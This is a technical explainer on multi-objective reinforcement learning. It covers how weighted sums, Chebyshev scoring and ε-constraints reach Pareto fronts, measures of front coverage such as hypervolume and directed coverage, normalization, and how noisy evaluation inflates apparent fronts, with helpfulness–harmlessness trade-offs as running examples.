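When there are only a few policies, each one is best over a whole region of weights, and those regions can have very different sizes. *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, 2014) gives an extreme example. An agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. Its objectives are a short trip, a valuable treasure and little time in deep water. Ten policies are on the front, and each is best for some weights, but one is best over 95% of the weight space. A search in steps of 0.001, or about 500,000 weight vectors, found only seven of the ten.

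Their other three-objective test was much easier. An agent could bring home gold, gems, both or neither, and each of the four best policies had a large region of weights. Choosing weights at random still took more than 50 attempts on average to find all four. (With Chebyshev scoring, a non-linear alternative to the weighted sum, most policies in the two-objective submarine game turned up at scattered weights instead of in one interval each.)

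An imperfect solver can add further gaps. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) used a computer to choose where to put material in a beam fixed at one end, with 100 evenly spaced weights to trade off lightness against stiffness. When the settings allowed fine detail, the designs clustered around 45% of the full volume and were sparser near 60%. When the settings allowed only thick bars, there was a large gap near 73%, where the best designs changed from one internal opening to three.

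De Weer and colleagues attribute the clusters at least partly to the slope rule, and the holes to the solver, which finds designs that are only locally best. A slight change in weight can lead it to a completely different layout, on another curve with another slope. Neural-network training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy either, so a gap between two trained models may come from the training runs as well as from the front.

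### Near-identical robot trajectories

Botros, Wilde and colleagues show this bunching in robot route planning in *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*. A vehicle with a limited turning radius has to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal by a route that is short and smooth, with little jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Seven evenly spaced weights gave several almost identical trajectories and left a large gap in the front, with too little variety among the shorter routes.

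They trace this to the shape of the graph of the best achievable weighted sum against the weight. In maximization terms, the slope of that graph at w is J₁(π_w) − J₂(π_w). Towards one end of the weight range, the graph was almost straight, so the slope and the trajectory hardly changed. Towards the other end, it curved sharply, and the evenly spaced grid had too few weights there.

How much a gap in the front matters depends on the user's preferences. If those preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, a gap on a nearly straight stretch matters little, because the points at either end score almost as well as those in between. But a user who wants a reasonable amount of both objectives may find nothing suitable.

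The robot experiments show that even users of the first kind can be served poorly. For each set of trajectories, Botros and colleagues found the weight vector that the set served worst and measured how far the set's best trajectory fell short of the ideal one for those weights. With three objectives, increasing the number of uniformly chosen weight vectors from 6 to 13 reduced the average shortfall only from 0.67 to 0.65.

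The same problem can limit what a robot learns about its user. In another simulation, the robot repeatedly offered a simulated user two trajectories from a prepared set and inferred the user's weights from the choices. When the set came from uniformly chosen weights, learning eventually stalled, because some sets had no trajectory close to what the user wanted. Learning also stalled with larger sets made the same way.

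## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum never reach?

Suppose a developer has three policies, with reward vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight selects (4, 4), however fine the grid of weights.

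A point on the front that no weight vector selects is *unsupported*. The middle policy, at (4, 4), lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), where the front bends inward. It would have to reach (5, 5) before any weight could select it. In the five-assistant example, B at (5, 8) was supported because it lies above the line from A to D. If B's harmlessness score fell to 6, B would still be on the front, but at every weight either A or D would have a higher weighted sum.

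### Averages and single runs

Suppose the developer flips a fair coin before each run and uses (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. The average reward is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). If coin flips are acceptable, then (4, 4) isn't on the front, so the weighted sum hasn't missed a trade-off.

A user who needs both objectives in every run would still prefer (4, 4). Suppose this user's *utility*, or satisfaction, is the smaller of the two rewards. We can either average the rewards across runs and then compute the utility, or compute each run's utility and then average those.

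| | Coin flip | Always (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the average reward | 5 | 4 |
| Average utility per run | 0 | 4 |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). It calls the utility of the average reward the scalarized expected return (SER), and the average utility per run the expected scalarized return (ESR). SER is appropriate when people use a policy many times and the rewards add up. ESR is appropriate when they use it only a few times, or when each run serves a different person, since a patient who gets one course of treatment doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients.

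Most conversations with an AI assistant are closer to the patient's case. A model that flipped a coin to decide whether to comply or refuse could have middling averages for helpfulness and harmlessness while giving hardly anyone a careful answer.

Hayes and colleagues point out that the two measures always agree if utility is a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can express a need for both objectives in every run. Hayes and colleagues also explain why many reinforcement learning methods can't maximize average utility per run when utility isn't a weighted sum. These methods add the value of the current step to the value of the remaining steps, but the utility of a whole run is then not the sum of the utilities of its parts. If a run earns (10, 0) in its first half and (0, 10) in its second, each half has a utility of 0 for our user, but the whole run has a utility of 10.

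The timing of the coin flips also matters. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each step can earn 0.1 of either objective. An agent that flips a coin at every step will usually finish close to (5, 5), and the smaller of its two totals averages about 4.6. That is better than (4, 4) even for the user who needs both objectives. Unsupported points are therefore most valuable when one early choice decides the whole run. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) adds that they matter when the user wants a policy without randomness and has a utility that isn't a weighted sum.

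### Why two recent claims seem to conflict

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts" (fronts that bend inward). They consider this especially serious for language models. But Jiang and colleagues state that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, sweeping the weights reaches the whole front. Both statements are correct under their own assumptions. The disagreement is about whether the fronts in question bend inward.

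The argument that they don't starts from how often a policy takes each action in each state. Define the *state-action frequency*

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. Each objective is then a plain weighted total of these frequencies:

Jᵢ(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ), summed over all states and actions.

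The frequencies must be non-negative, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which runs start there or arrive from other states. These conditions are linear, so if two sets of frequencies satisfy them, their average does too. Any set that satisfies them also comes from a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

So if two reward vectors are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is too. This makes the set of achievable vectors *convex*. Its front can't bend inward, because points on a straight line across the bend would dominate the points below them. Every point on the front is therefore supported.

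Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved this convexity for randomized policies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that with finitely many states and actions, the achievable reward vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. A policy is therefore on the front exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

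The argument fails if policies must be deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state, because the average of two deterministic policies usually needs some randomness. That is why no choice of weights reached (4, 4). Qiu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can miss points whenever policies are under this restriction.

The front doesn't have to bend inward just because a language model's responses are random and its average rewards depend on its parameters in a highly non-convex way, though Lu, Wang and colleagues give this as another reason to expect inward bends. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives a response worth (1, 0) with probability sin²θ, and otherwise a response worth (0, 1). Each average reward rises and falls repeatedly as θ increases, but the achievable reward vectors still form a straight line segment.

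Their experiments don't show an inward bend either. They report that changing the weights during training gave fronts that dominate those from fixed weights, though they compared against only three fixed weight vectors. No achievable point dominates a point on the true front, so an unsupported point can't dominate a supported one. If another policy dominates the result of training with fixed positive weights, that training failed to maximize its weighted sum. So changing the weights may well help training, but probably not by reaching unsupported points.

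### Flat faces

A sweep of the weights may miss some points on the front even when every point is supported. If the developer can mix (10, 0) and (0, 10) in any proportion, the front is the straight line between them. Every mixture ties at equal weights, as in the two-response example without its KL penalty, so changing the weight from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the result from one end of the front to the other.

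Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, note that trying every weight isn't enough to construct a front. They study agents judged on their long-run average cost and build the front from its corners. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in just one state. The agent can reach any point on the edge between two corners by randomizing only in that state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) used similar geometry for the case where later rewards count for less.

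To land halfway between two corner policies, an agent may need to choose between their actions with unequal probabilities. Suppose the policies differ in one state, where the first spends 10% of its time and the second spends 30%. The agent should then take the first policy's action 25% of the time when it is in that state.

Subtracting the same KL penalty from both objectives curves the flat faces, as it did in the two-response example, so each weight has a single best policy. The proof by Jiang and colleagues also requires that the agent can set its action probabilities freely in every state and visits every state often enough.

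Their result describes the front of the penalized objectives, which can differ a lot from what a user wants. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), all equally likely before training. With β = 1 and equal weights, the trained policy gives each extreme response 42% of the time and the balanced one 16% of the time, so 84% of its responses are useless to a user who needs both objectives met in one response. Its average reward is about (4.84, 4.84), or (4.76, 4.76) after the penalty. Always giving the balanced response would score only (2.90, 2.90) after the penalty, so that policy isn't on the penalized front, and no weight can select it.

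### Models with limited capacity

The convexity argument also assumes that the model can represent every policy. A small network may be able to represent two policies but no single policy that averages them. The translation experiments by Xin and colleagues left open whether a weighted sum can reach the whole front of a neural network. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) partly answered this question in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, where they found that a weighted sum can't in general reach the whole front of a simple model.

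In one model, a linear network predicts k quantities from a single shared hidden layer of q units. If q is at least k, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once, so the front is a single point. If q is smaller, doing better on one task can mean doing worse on another. With one hidden unit, the achievable scores form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Balanced compromises can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum can reach them there.

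Suppose the best possible predictions for each of three tasks form a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of −0.25, so the tasks conflict mildly. A network with one hidden unit can capture about 0.36 of every task, or 0.625 of any two tasks and none of the third. If the task weights sum to 1, the balanced network's weighted sum is always about 0.36. But the two tasks with the most weight have at least two thirds of the total, so a network that captures only those two scores at least about 0.42. The balanced network is therefore never optimal for any choice of weights, even though it is on the front.

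Hu and colleagues prove that with one hidden unit, the front lies on a single surface only if the signs of some tasks' predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks conflict. Two tasks always meet this condition, so the valley can appear only with three or more. That may be one reason the weighted sum did so well in the translation experiments, which mostly used two languages, though those networks weren't linear.

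Hu and colleagues also propose randomization as a remedy. In the three-task example, choosing at random among the three networks that each serve two tasks captures 0.42 of each task on average. This works for average scores, but each prediction still comes from a network that does not serve one of the tasks.

| Assumptions | Can a weighted sum reach every point on the front? |
|---|---|
| Any randomized policy is possible | Yes, but all the points on a flat face tie at the same weights |
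| Any randomized policy is possible, with the same KL penalty in both objectives | Yes, with a single best policy at each weight, but on the front of penalized scores |
| Policies must be deterministic | Not always |
| The model can't represent every policy | Not always, unless developers can also choose between whole models at random |

Large language models sample their responses and are usually trained with a KL penalty, so the second row applies. But they can't set the probability of every response to every prompt independently, so the fourth row also applies. The convexity theorem therefore doesn't determine whether their fronts bend inward.

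### Chebyshev scoring

The simplest way to find unsupported points in a short list of policies is to check which policies dominate which. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such comparisons recover a front of any shape. But a neural network can represent far too many policies to compare in pairs, so developers need a score they can optimize.

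*Chebyshev scoring* (also spelled Tchebycheff) judges each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For the three policies, it works like this:

1. Find the best achievable value of each objective separately. Both are 10, so the ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy reaches.
2. Subtract each policy's rewards from the ideal. The shortfalls are (0, 10) for the first policy, (10, 0) for the second and (6, 6) for the third.
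3. Multiply each shortfall by its objective's weight and keep the larger result. Equal weights give 5, 5 and 3.
4. Choose the policy with the smallest result, which is (4, 4).

In general, if zᵢ is the best achievable value of objective i, we choose the policy that maximizes

−maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ(π)).

Any weight between 0.375 and 0.625 on the first objective selects (4, 4). *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Giagkiozis and Fleming, 2015) cites a theorem that every point on a front is optimal under Chebyshev scoring for some weight vector, even if the front bends inward.

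Ties can still lead a solver to choose a dominated policy. Suppose we add a fourth policy at (4, 3). With a weight of 0.6 on the first objective, it ties with (4, 4), because both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3.6. The solver could then return (4, 3), even though (4, 4) dominates it. One way to prevent this is to choose the tied policy with the highest total reward.

Chebyshev scoring can also pick out individual points on a flat face. On the line of mixtures between (10, 0) and (0, 10), weight w gives the point (10w, 10(1 − w)), so each mixture has its own weight. Qiu and colleagues favour Chebyshev scoring over the weighted sum for this reason.

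However, it doesn't automatically help the user who needs both objectives in every run. If coin flips are possible and we score average rewards, equal weights select the (5, 5) mixture. We get (4, 4) only if we score each run before averaging. Every run of the coin flip then has a largest weighted shortfall of 5, while (4, 4) has 3.

Training with this score is harder because the maximum makes it non-smooth. Qiu and colleagues turn the problem into a game. Extra weights shift towards the objective with the larger weighted shortfall, while the policy improves the current weighted sum. Their guarantees cover only randomized policies, whose fronts have no unsupported points anyway, and they leave deterministic policies as an open problem. Applied to our three policies, the same idea would switch between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and never choose (4, 4).

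In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Chebyshev scoring with non-convex objectives to look for policies that no small change can improve on every objective at once. This is a weaker requirement than being on the front, since a large change might still improve every objective.

### The ε-constraint method

The *ε-constraint method* replaces the weights with a minimum requirement. With two objectives, we maximize J₁(π) among the policies with J₂(π) ≥ ε, then repeat with other values of ε. Jiang and colleagues list it among the classical approaches and cite a textbook by Vira Chankong and Yacov Haimes.

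For the three policies, the steps are:

1. Set ε = 0. Every policy qualifies, and (10, 0) has the highest first reward.
2. Raise ε to 3. This rules out (10, 0), and (4, 4) has the highest first reward of the remaining two.
3. Raise ε to 5. Only (0, 10) qualifies.

This finds all three policies. A requirement is also often easier to explain than a weight, because "at least 4 on the second objective" has a clear meaning, while the effect of "40% of the weight on the second objective" depends on the units and the shape of the front. But the developer has to know roughly what is achievable, because no policy can meet a requirement above 10. Ties need the same care as before, since (4, 3), if it were available, would tie with (4, 4) at ε = 3.

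Choosing at random between (10, 0) and (0, 10) changes the result here too. If the *average* second reward must be at least 4, using (10, 0) in 60% of runs and (0, 10) in the rest gives an average of (6, 4), which dominates (4, 4). But if every run must earn a second reward of at least 4, that mixture fails in 60% of runs, and (4, 4) is again the best choice.

Evenly spaced requirements can also give poorly spread results. Raising ε from 0 to 10 in steps of 1 selects (10, 0) once, (4, 4) four times and (0, 10) six times.

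### Reaching every point unevenly

Chebyshev scoring doesn't solve the spacing problem of weighted sums. We can check this on ZDT1, a standard test problem whose front is y₂ = 1 − √y₁, where y₁ and y₂ are the two losses. If we score each objective as 1 minus its loss, the ideal point is (1, 1) and the losses are the shortfalls. Chebyshev scoring picks the point where the weighted shortfalls are equal, so wy₁ = (1 − w)y₂.

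Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UMOEA/D*, give the solution. They divide each shortfall by its weight instead of multiplying, which with two objectives just swaps the weights. With λ = 1 − w,

y₁ = kλ and y₂ = k(1 − λ), where k = (2 − λ − √(4λ − 3λ²)) / (2(1 − λ)²).

The formula for k applies when λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the losses are 1 and 0. Five evenly spaced weights give these scores:

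| Weight on the first objective | First score | Second score | Distance from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |

Each point on this front has a different ratio of shortfalls, and therefore its own weight, so Chebyshev scoring can reach all of them. But its results are unevenly spaced, with the largest gap 1.8 times the smallest. A weighted sum's results are spaced less evenly on the same front, and two of the five are identical. Using a finer grid of weights doesn't make the Chebyshev gaps more equal. With 101 weights, the largest is about nine times the smallest, because the result moves very quickly as w approaches 1.

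Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. Let h be the map from weights to points on the front. They assume that the objectives are smooth, that every direction from the ideal point meets the front, and that no policy merely ties with a better one. As the number of evenly spread weights grows, the density of the resulting points approaches

(1/A) · |det J(h⁻¹)|,

where A is the size of the weight space and J(h⁻¹) is the matrix of derivatives of the map from points back to weights. With two objectives, the density is inversely proportional to the traversal speed, so points crowd together where the result moves slowly. The spacing is even if h only stretches and shifts the weights by constant amounts, as it does on the straight line of coin flips.

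The front of a related test problem, ZDT2, follows the curve y₂ = 1 − y₁² and bends inward along its whole length, so a weighted sum can find only the two endpoints. Chebyshev scoring reaches every point between them, but Jiang and colleagues still had to adjust its weights to improve the spacing.

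## How is coverage measured, and how many points are enough?

Mixtures of the policies at (10, 0) and (0, 10) lie on the straight front x + y = 10, where x and y are the average rewards. Suppose a developer keeps four policies on this front, at (1, 9), (2, 8), (5, 5) and (9, 1). We can score this sample, S, in at least six ways.

### Six measures on four points

*Hypervolume* is the area that the sample dominates, measured from a fixed reference point, or the volume when there are three objectives. From (0, 0), the region under S is a staircase with height 9 until x = 1, 8 until x = 2, 5 until x = 5 and 1 until x = 9, so its area is 9 + 8 + 15 + 4 = 36. The whole front dominates an area of 50.

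*Inverted generational distance* (IGD) starts from a list A of target points along the front. It averages the distance from each target to the nearest policy in the sample P:

IGD = (1/|A|) · Σ minₚ ‖a − p‖, summed over all targets a.

With the 11 targets (0, 10), (1, 9), …, (10, 0), four distances are 0, six are 1.41 and one is 2.83, so the average is 1.03. Branke (2023) points out in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* that calculating this average requires an approximation of the true front, which nobody has for real problems. The reference front that Tan and colleagues assembled is one substitute.

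*Covering distance* takes the worst case over the front F:

max over f in F of minₚ ‖f − p‖.

For S, the worst-served point is (7, 3), which is 2.83 away from both (5, 5) and (9, 1).

The other three measures use only distances within the sample. The *smallest pairwise distance* in S is 1.41, between (1, 9) and (2, 8). A low value means two policies are nearly duplicates. The gaps between neighbours are 1.41, 4.24 and 5.66. Their *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.47. The *ratio of largest to smallest gap* is 4.

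Now take a second sample T, with policies at (1, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (7, 1).

| Measure | Better when | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | larger | 36 | 25 |
| IGD | smaller | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| Covering distance | smaller | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Smallest pairwise distance | larger | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Coefficient of variation of the gaps | smaller | 0.47 | 0 |
| Largest gap / smallest gap | smaller | 4 | 1 |

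T scores best on the last three measures and has perfectly even spacing, but it lies well below the front, and a policy in S dominates every policy in T. Those three measures don't reflect this because they don't depend on where the front is. Reporting only the evenness of the gaps therefore doesn't show that a paper's policies are good.

The two gap measures also require policies to be ordered along the front, which is possible only with two objectives. With three, the front is usually a surface, and a policy can have neighbours in every direction. Jiang and colleagues, who use the gap ratio, leave fronts with more than two objectives to future work.

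### Different measures have different best sets

Even among samples on the front, there is no single best set of four. On the line x + y = 10, three of the measures have three different optima:

| Measure to optimize | First rewards of the four policies | Smallest pairwise distance | Covering distance | Hypervolume from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest pairwise distance | 0, 3.33, 6.67, 10 | 4.71 | 2.36 | 33.3 |
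| Covering distance | 1.25, 3.75, 6.25, 8.75 | 3.54 | 1.77 | 39.1 |
| Hypervolume | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 40 |

All three sets have equal gaps, so the coefficient of variation and the gap ratio can't distinguish them. They differ in how close they come to the ends. Spreading the policies as far apart as possible puts one at each end. Minimizing the covering distance leaves half a gap between each outermost policy and the nearest end, since that policy can serve users on both sides.

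The first two goals are related, though. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, when the smallest distance δ between any two sampled policies is as large as possible, the covering distance is at most δ. Roughly, if some point on the front were more than δ from every sampled policy, the developer could take the two policies closest to each other, replace one with a policy at that point, and get a better-separated sample.

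The choice of reference point can reverse a hypervolume comparison. With the reference point at (0, 0), a policy at either end of the line dominates no area because it scores zero on one objective. S therefore has a larger hypervolume than the set that includes both ends, 36 compared with 33.3. With the reference point at (−4, −4), S has the smaller hypervolume, 124 compared with 129.3.

Alignment papers don't always use hypervolume to measure coverage. *APEX* (2026), which trains image generators on several rewards, uses a different reference point for each of three hypervolume comparisons. In the main one, the reference point is the base model's performance and each method contributes only its final model, so the hypervolume is just the volume of a box. *APEX* describes this number as a measure of overall improvement. It can't show whether a method offers a variety of trade-offs.

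### Why maximizing hypervolume doesn't space points evenly

Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) showed in *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* that, for two objectives, the density of points chosen to maximise hypervolume depends only on the slope of the front. Researchers had disagreed for years about which parts of a front hypervolume favours. Some thought it favoured stretches that bend one way, others thought it favoured the ends, and others reported that the points were well distributed.

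We can reconstruct the argument in four steps. Let the front be the curve y = f(x).

1. Between two neighbouring policies a horizontal distance Δ apart, the staircase misses a region that is nearly a triangle. Its width is Δ and its height is |f′(x)|Δ, so its area is ½|f′(x)|Δ².
2. If N policies have density δ(x) along the horizontal axis, then Δ is about 1/(Nδ(x)), and the total missed area is about (1/2N) ∫ |f′(x)|/δ(x) dx.
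3. Minimizing this, with the density required to integrate to 1, gives δ(x) proportional to √|f′(x)|.
4. Dividing by √(1 + f′(x)²) converts this to a density per unit of length along the front:

√|f′(x)| / √(1 + f′(x)²).

When policies are chosen to maximize hypervolume, their density along the front is highest where the slope is −1 and falls to zero where the front is flat or vertical. Their spacing is therefore even only on a straight front, where the slope is constant. On a quarter-circle, about 62% of the policies would fall in the middle half of the arc, compared with 50% under even spacing.

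Auger and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation for large N is partly heuristic, but they prove the straight-line case exactly, and their numerical searches with 50 points on standard test problems agreed with the formula.

They also found that some fronts, including the quarter-circle, have ends that no reference point can bring into the best set. Moving a point a tiny distance along the front from (1, 0) gives up almost none of the first objective and gains much more of the second, so it always increases the hypervolume. A developer who selects policies by hypervolume alone could therefore lose the most helpful and the most harmless ones. The usual advice had been to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores on the front, but that isn't always enough to include the ends.

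With three objectives, the policies that maximize hypervolume may be unevenly spaced even on a straight front. In *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions*, Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021) give an example with policies at (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0) and a reference point of (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The volume that only the middle policy dominates is 0.375. Moving that policy to (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) makes the spacing uneven but increases the volume to 0.384, because the move gains on two objectives and loses on only one. Shang and colleagues also found uneven sets that beat an even grid on a flat triangular front. The even grid is only locally best there, meaning that adding one more point and then dropping the least useful one doesn't improve it.

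### What should a good measure guarantee?

A developer often has many policies on the front already but wants to show users only a few. Boehmer and Wittmann (2026), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare measures for this task by which reasonable requirements each one meets. They use Manhattan distance, which sums the differences across objectives.

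Suppose a list contains only the options (1, 0) and (0, ε), where ε is tiny, and only one can be shown. Most people would choose (1, 0), because it is far better on the first objective and almost as good on the second. But the covering distance is the same for either choice, because each option is 1 + ε away from the other.

Their new measure, *directed coverage*, counts only what a user would lose. If we show policy s to someone who wanted policy a, the loss is

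Σ max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0), summed over the objectives.

Showing a user the policy (1, 0) instead of (0, ε) loses ε, while showing (0, ε) instead of (1, 0) loses 1. The directed coverage of a selection is the largest such loss over every policy on the list, assuming that each user gets the best substitute from the selection.

Boehmer and Wittmann then test directed coverage, covering distance and smallest pairwise distance against five axioms:

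| Axiom | Smallest pairwise distance | Covering distance | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monotonicity*: improving a selected policy never removes it | No | No | Yes |
| *ε-split proofness*: replacing a policy with two near-copies never gets both selected or disturbs the other choices | Yes | No | No |
| *Extremism monotonicity*: a selected policy with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays selected if that score becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
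| *Standout consistency*: a policy is always selected if its smallest lead over any other exceeds every other policy's lead over it | No | No | Yes |
| *Outlier consistency*: a policy is always selected if it is farther from all the others than any two of them are from each other | No | Yes | No |

The failures of monotonicity are the most troubling. Under either of the two older measures, a developer could improve a policy on one objective and cause it to be dropped from the list. This can happen when the improved policy moves closer to the others, because they then cover it more easily.

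The last three axioms are more a matter of taste, since someone who wants to see everything possible will care about outliers, while someone who wants good options will care about standouts. Directed coverage is the most useful measure for choosing among finished assistants, because it measures the most that any user could lose. Covering distance is better for finding unexplored stretches of a front.

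The choice of measure matters in practice. Boehmer and Wittmann applied all three measures to six sets of policies for simulated robots with two objectives. When they selected a quarter of the policies to optimize directed coverage, the covering distance averaged 4.8 times the best possible. The average hypervolumes of the three selections, however, were within 1% of each other. So two samples can have almost the same hypervolume but very different gaps.

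Finding the best selection also gets harder as objectives are added. With two objectives, sorting policies by one score sorts them in reverse by the other. We can therefore place them along a line without changing any Manhattan distances, and a program can build the best selection step by step from one end in polynomial time for all three measures. With three objectives, the problem is NP-hard for the smallest pairwise distance and for covering distance, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Boehmer and Wittmann proved the same for directed coverage, first with four objectives and later with three. If every objective is a yes or no, the problem becomes easy again for any fixed number of objectives, because d such objectives allow at most 2ᵈ different policies.

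### Units and normalization

Because distances depend on units, a change of units can make an evenly spaced sample look uneven. For example, three policies at (0, 10), (8, 8) and (10, 0) have gaps of 8.25 between neighbors. If we record the second objective out of 100 instead of 10, the gaps become 21.5 and 80.0, so the larger is 3.7 times the smaller.

Hypervolume is less sensitive to the scale of the objectives. If one objective is multiplied by 10 and the reference point is moved to match, every hypervolume is also multiplied by 10, so the ranking doesn't change. The same policies still maximize hypervolume, although they may look more or less evenly spaced in the new units.

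The usual way to make distances comparable across objectives is to rescale each objective so that its best value on the front becomes 1 and its worst becomes 0. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Boundary-Rejection-Sampling for Computing Pareto Fronts Efficiently and Uniformly*, do this before sampling fronts with three objectives, although they minimize, so the best value becomes 0. They find the best values by optimizing each objective separately. The worst values must be known already or reconstructed from those solutions.

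That reconstruction works with two objectives, provided that ties don't produce a dominated solution, because the worst score on one objective occurs where the other is at its best. It can fail with three. Suppose the front contains (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5), (5, 5, 10) and (8, 8, 0). Each of the first three points has the best score on one objective, and the lowest score among them on the third objective is 5, but the fourth point scores 0 on that objective.

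Normalization also gives the full range of each objective equal weight. If harmlessness varies between 98% and 99% along a front and helpfulness varies between 40% and 90%, normalization treats one percentage point of harmlessness as equal to 50 points of helpfulness. That could be right if the remaining failures are catastrophic, but it is a value judgement that normalization applies automatically.

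When the range is estimated from a narrow sample, the lowest and highest sampled scores become 0 and 1 by definition, so the sample seems to reach both ends of the front however much it has missed. Someone who later finds a more extreme policy has to recompute every distance. Normalized distances from papers that used different ranges aren't comparable, so papers should publish their raw scores and the ranges they used.

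### How the number of points grows

For m objectives, a grid that divides the weights into H equal steps has

(H + m − 1)! / (H! · (m − 1)!)

weight vectors. Steps of 0.1 mean H = 10.

| Objectives | Weight vectors in the grid | Vectors that give every objective some weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

With five objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, a developer who trains one model per weight vector needs 1,001 models, and 875 of them give at least one objective zero weight. With ten objectives, only the equal-weight vector gives every objective a nonzero weight. A regular grid therefore requires many models and distributes them badly. Coverage of the results is even worse, because evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced results.

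A front with m objectives usually has m − 1 dimensions, so halving the covering distance takes about 2^(m−1) times as many policies. That is twice as many for two objectives, four times for three and 16 times for five.

The *hypervolume regret* of a sample is the hypervolume of the whole front minus that of the sample. *Hypervolume in Biobjective Optimization Cannot Converge Faster Than Ω(1/p)* (Marescaux and Hansen, 2021) proves that on a wide class of fronts with two objectives, the regret of even the best p points can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/p. On a straight front, with the reference point at the worst score on each objective, the best p points miss exactly 1/(p + 1) of the total hypervolume. The best four points in our example dominated 40 out of 50, so they missed one fifth. Nine points would miss 10%, and 99 would miss 1%. *BONO-Bench* (2026) uses the same rate as a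 rule of thumb when computing reference fronts, with about 1/δ points for a hypervolume error of δ.

*Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Qiuyi Zhang, 2024) extends this to k objectives. The method draws random directions from the reference point and keeps the policy where each direction meets the front. With T policies, its regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(k+1)), up to constants. No method can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/(k−1)). For two objectives, this limit is the 1/T rate of Marescaux and Hansen. With five objectives, halving the regret takes about 16 times as many policies at the faster rate and 64 times as many at the slower one. Both rates assume that the solver finds the exact optimum every time, so training errors add to the regret.

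How many points are enough depends on the tolerance a developer chooses, and they can add policies until the sample meets it. If users of the straight front don't mind being half a point away from their ideal on each reward, ten policies are enough, with first rewards of 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 9.5. With three objectives, the same tolerance could take on the order of a hundred policies. There is no benefit to spacing policies more closely than the evaluation can distinguish.

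### Noise makes a front look better than it is

Suppose 20 policies are identical, with true scores of (5, 5), and every measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If we discard every policy that another seems to dominate, we should expect

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

policies to survive. They will look like a small front, and the highest first score will average about 6.9. A developer could easily see a trade-off here, although all 20 policies are the same. More careful measurement of each policy would shrink this false front without reducing the expected number of survivors.

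When evaluations are noisy, a policy can get onto the measured front because it is good or because noise raised its scores, and keeping the best-scoring points selects for both. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) shows this in a noisy simulation by re-evaluating each solution on the measured front 100 times. Each solution's new scores formed a cloud, and its original point was an outlier at the favourable edge.

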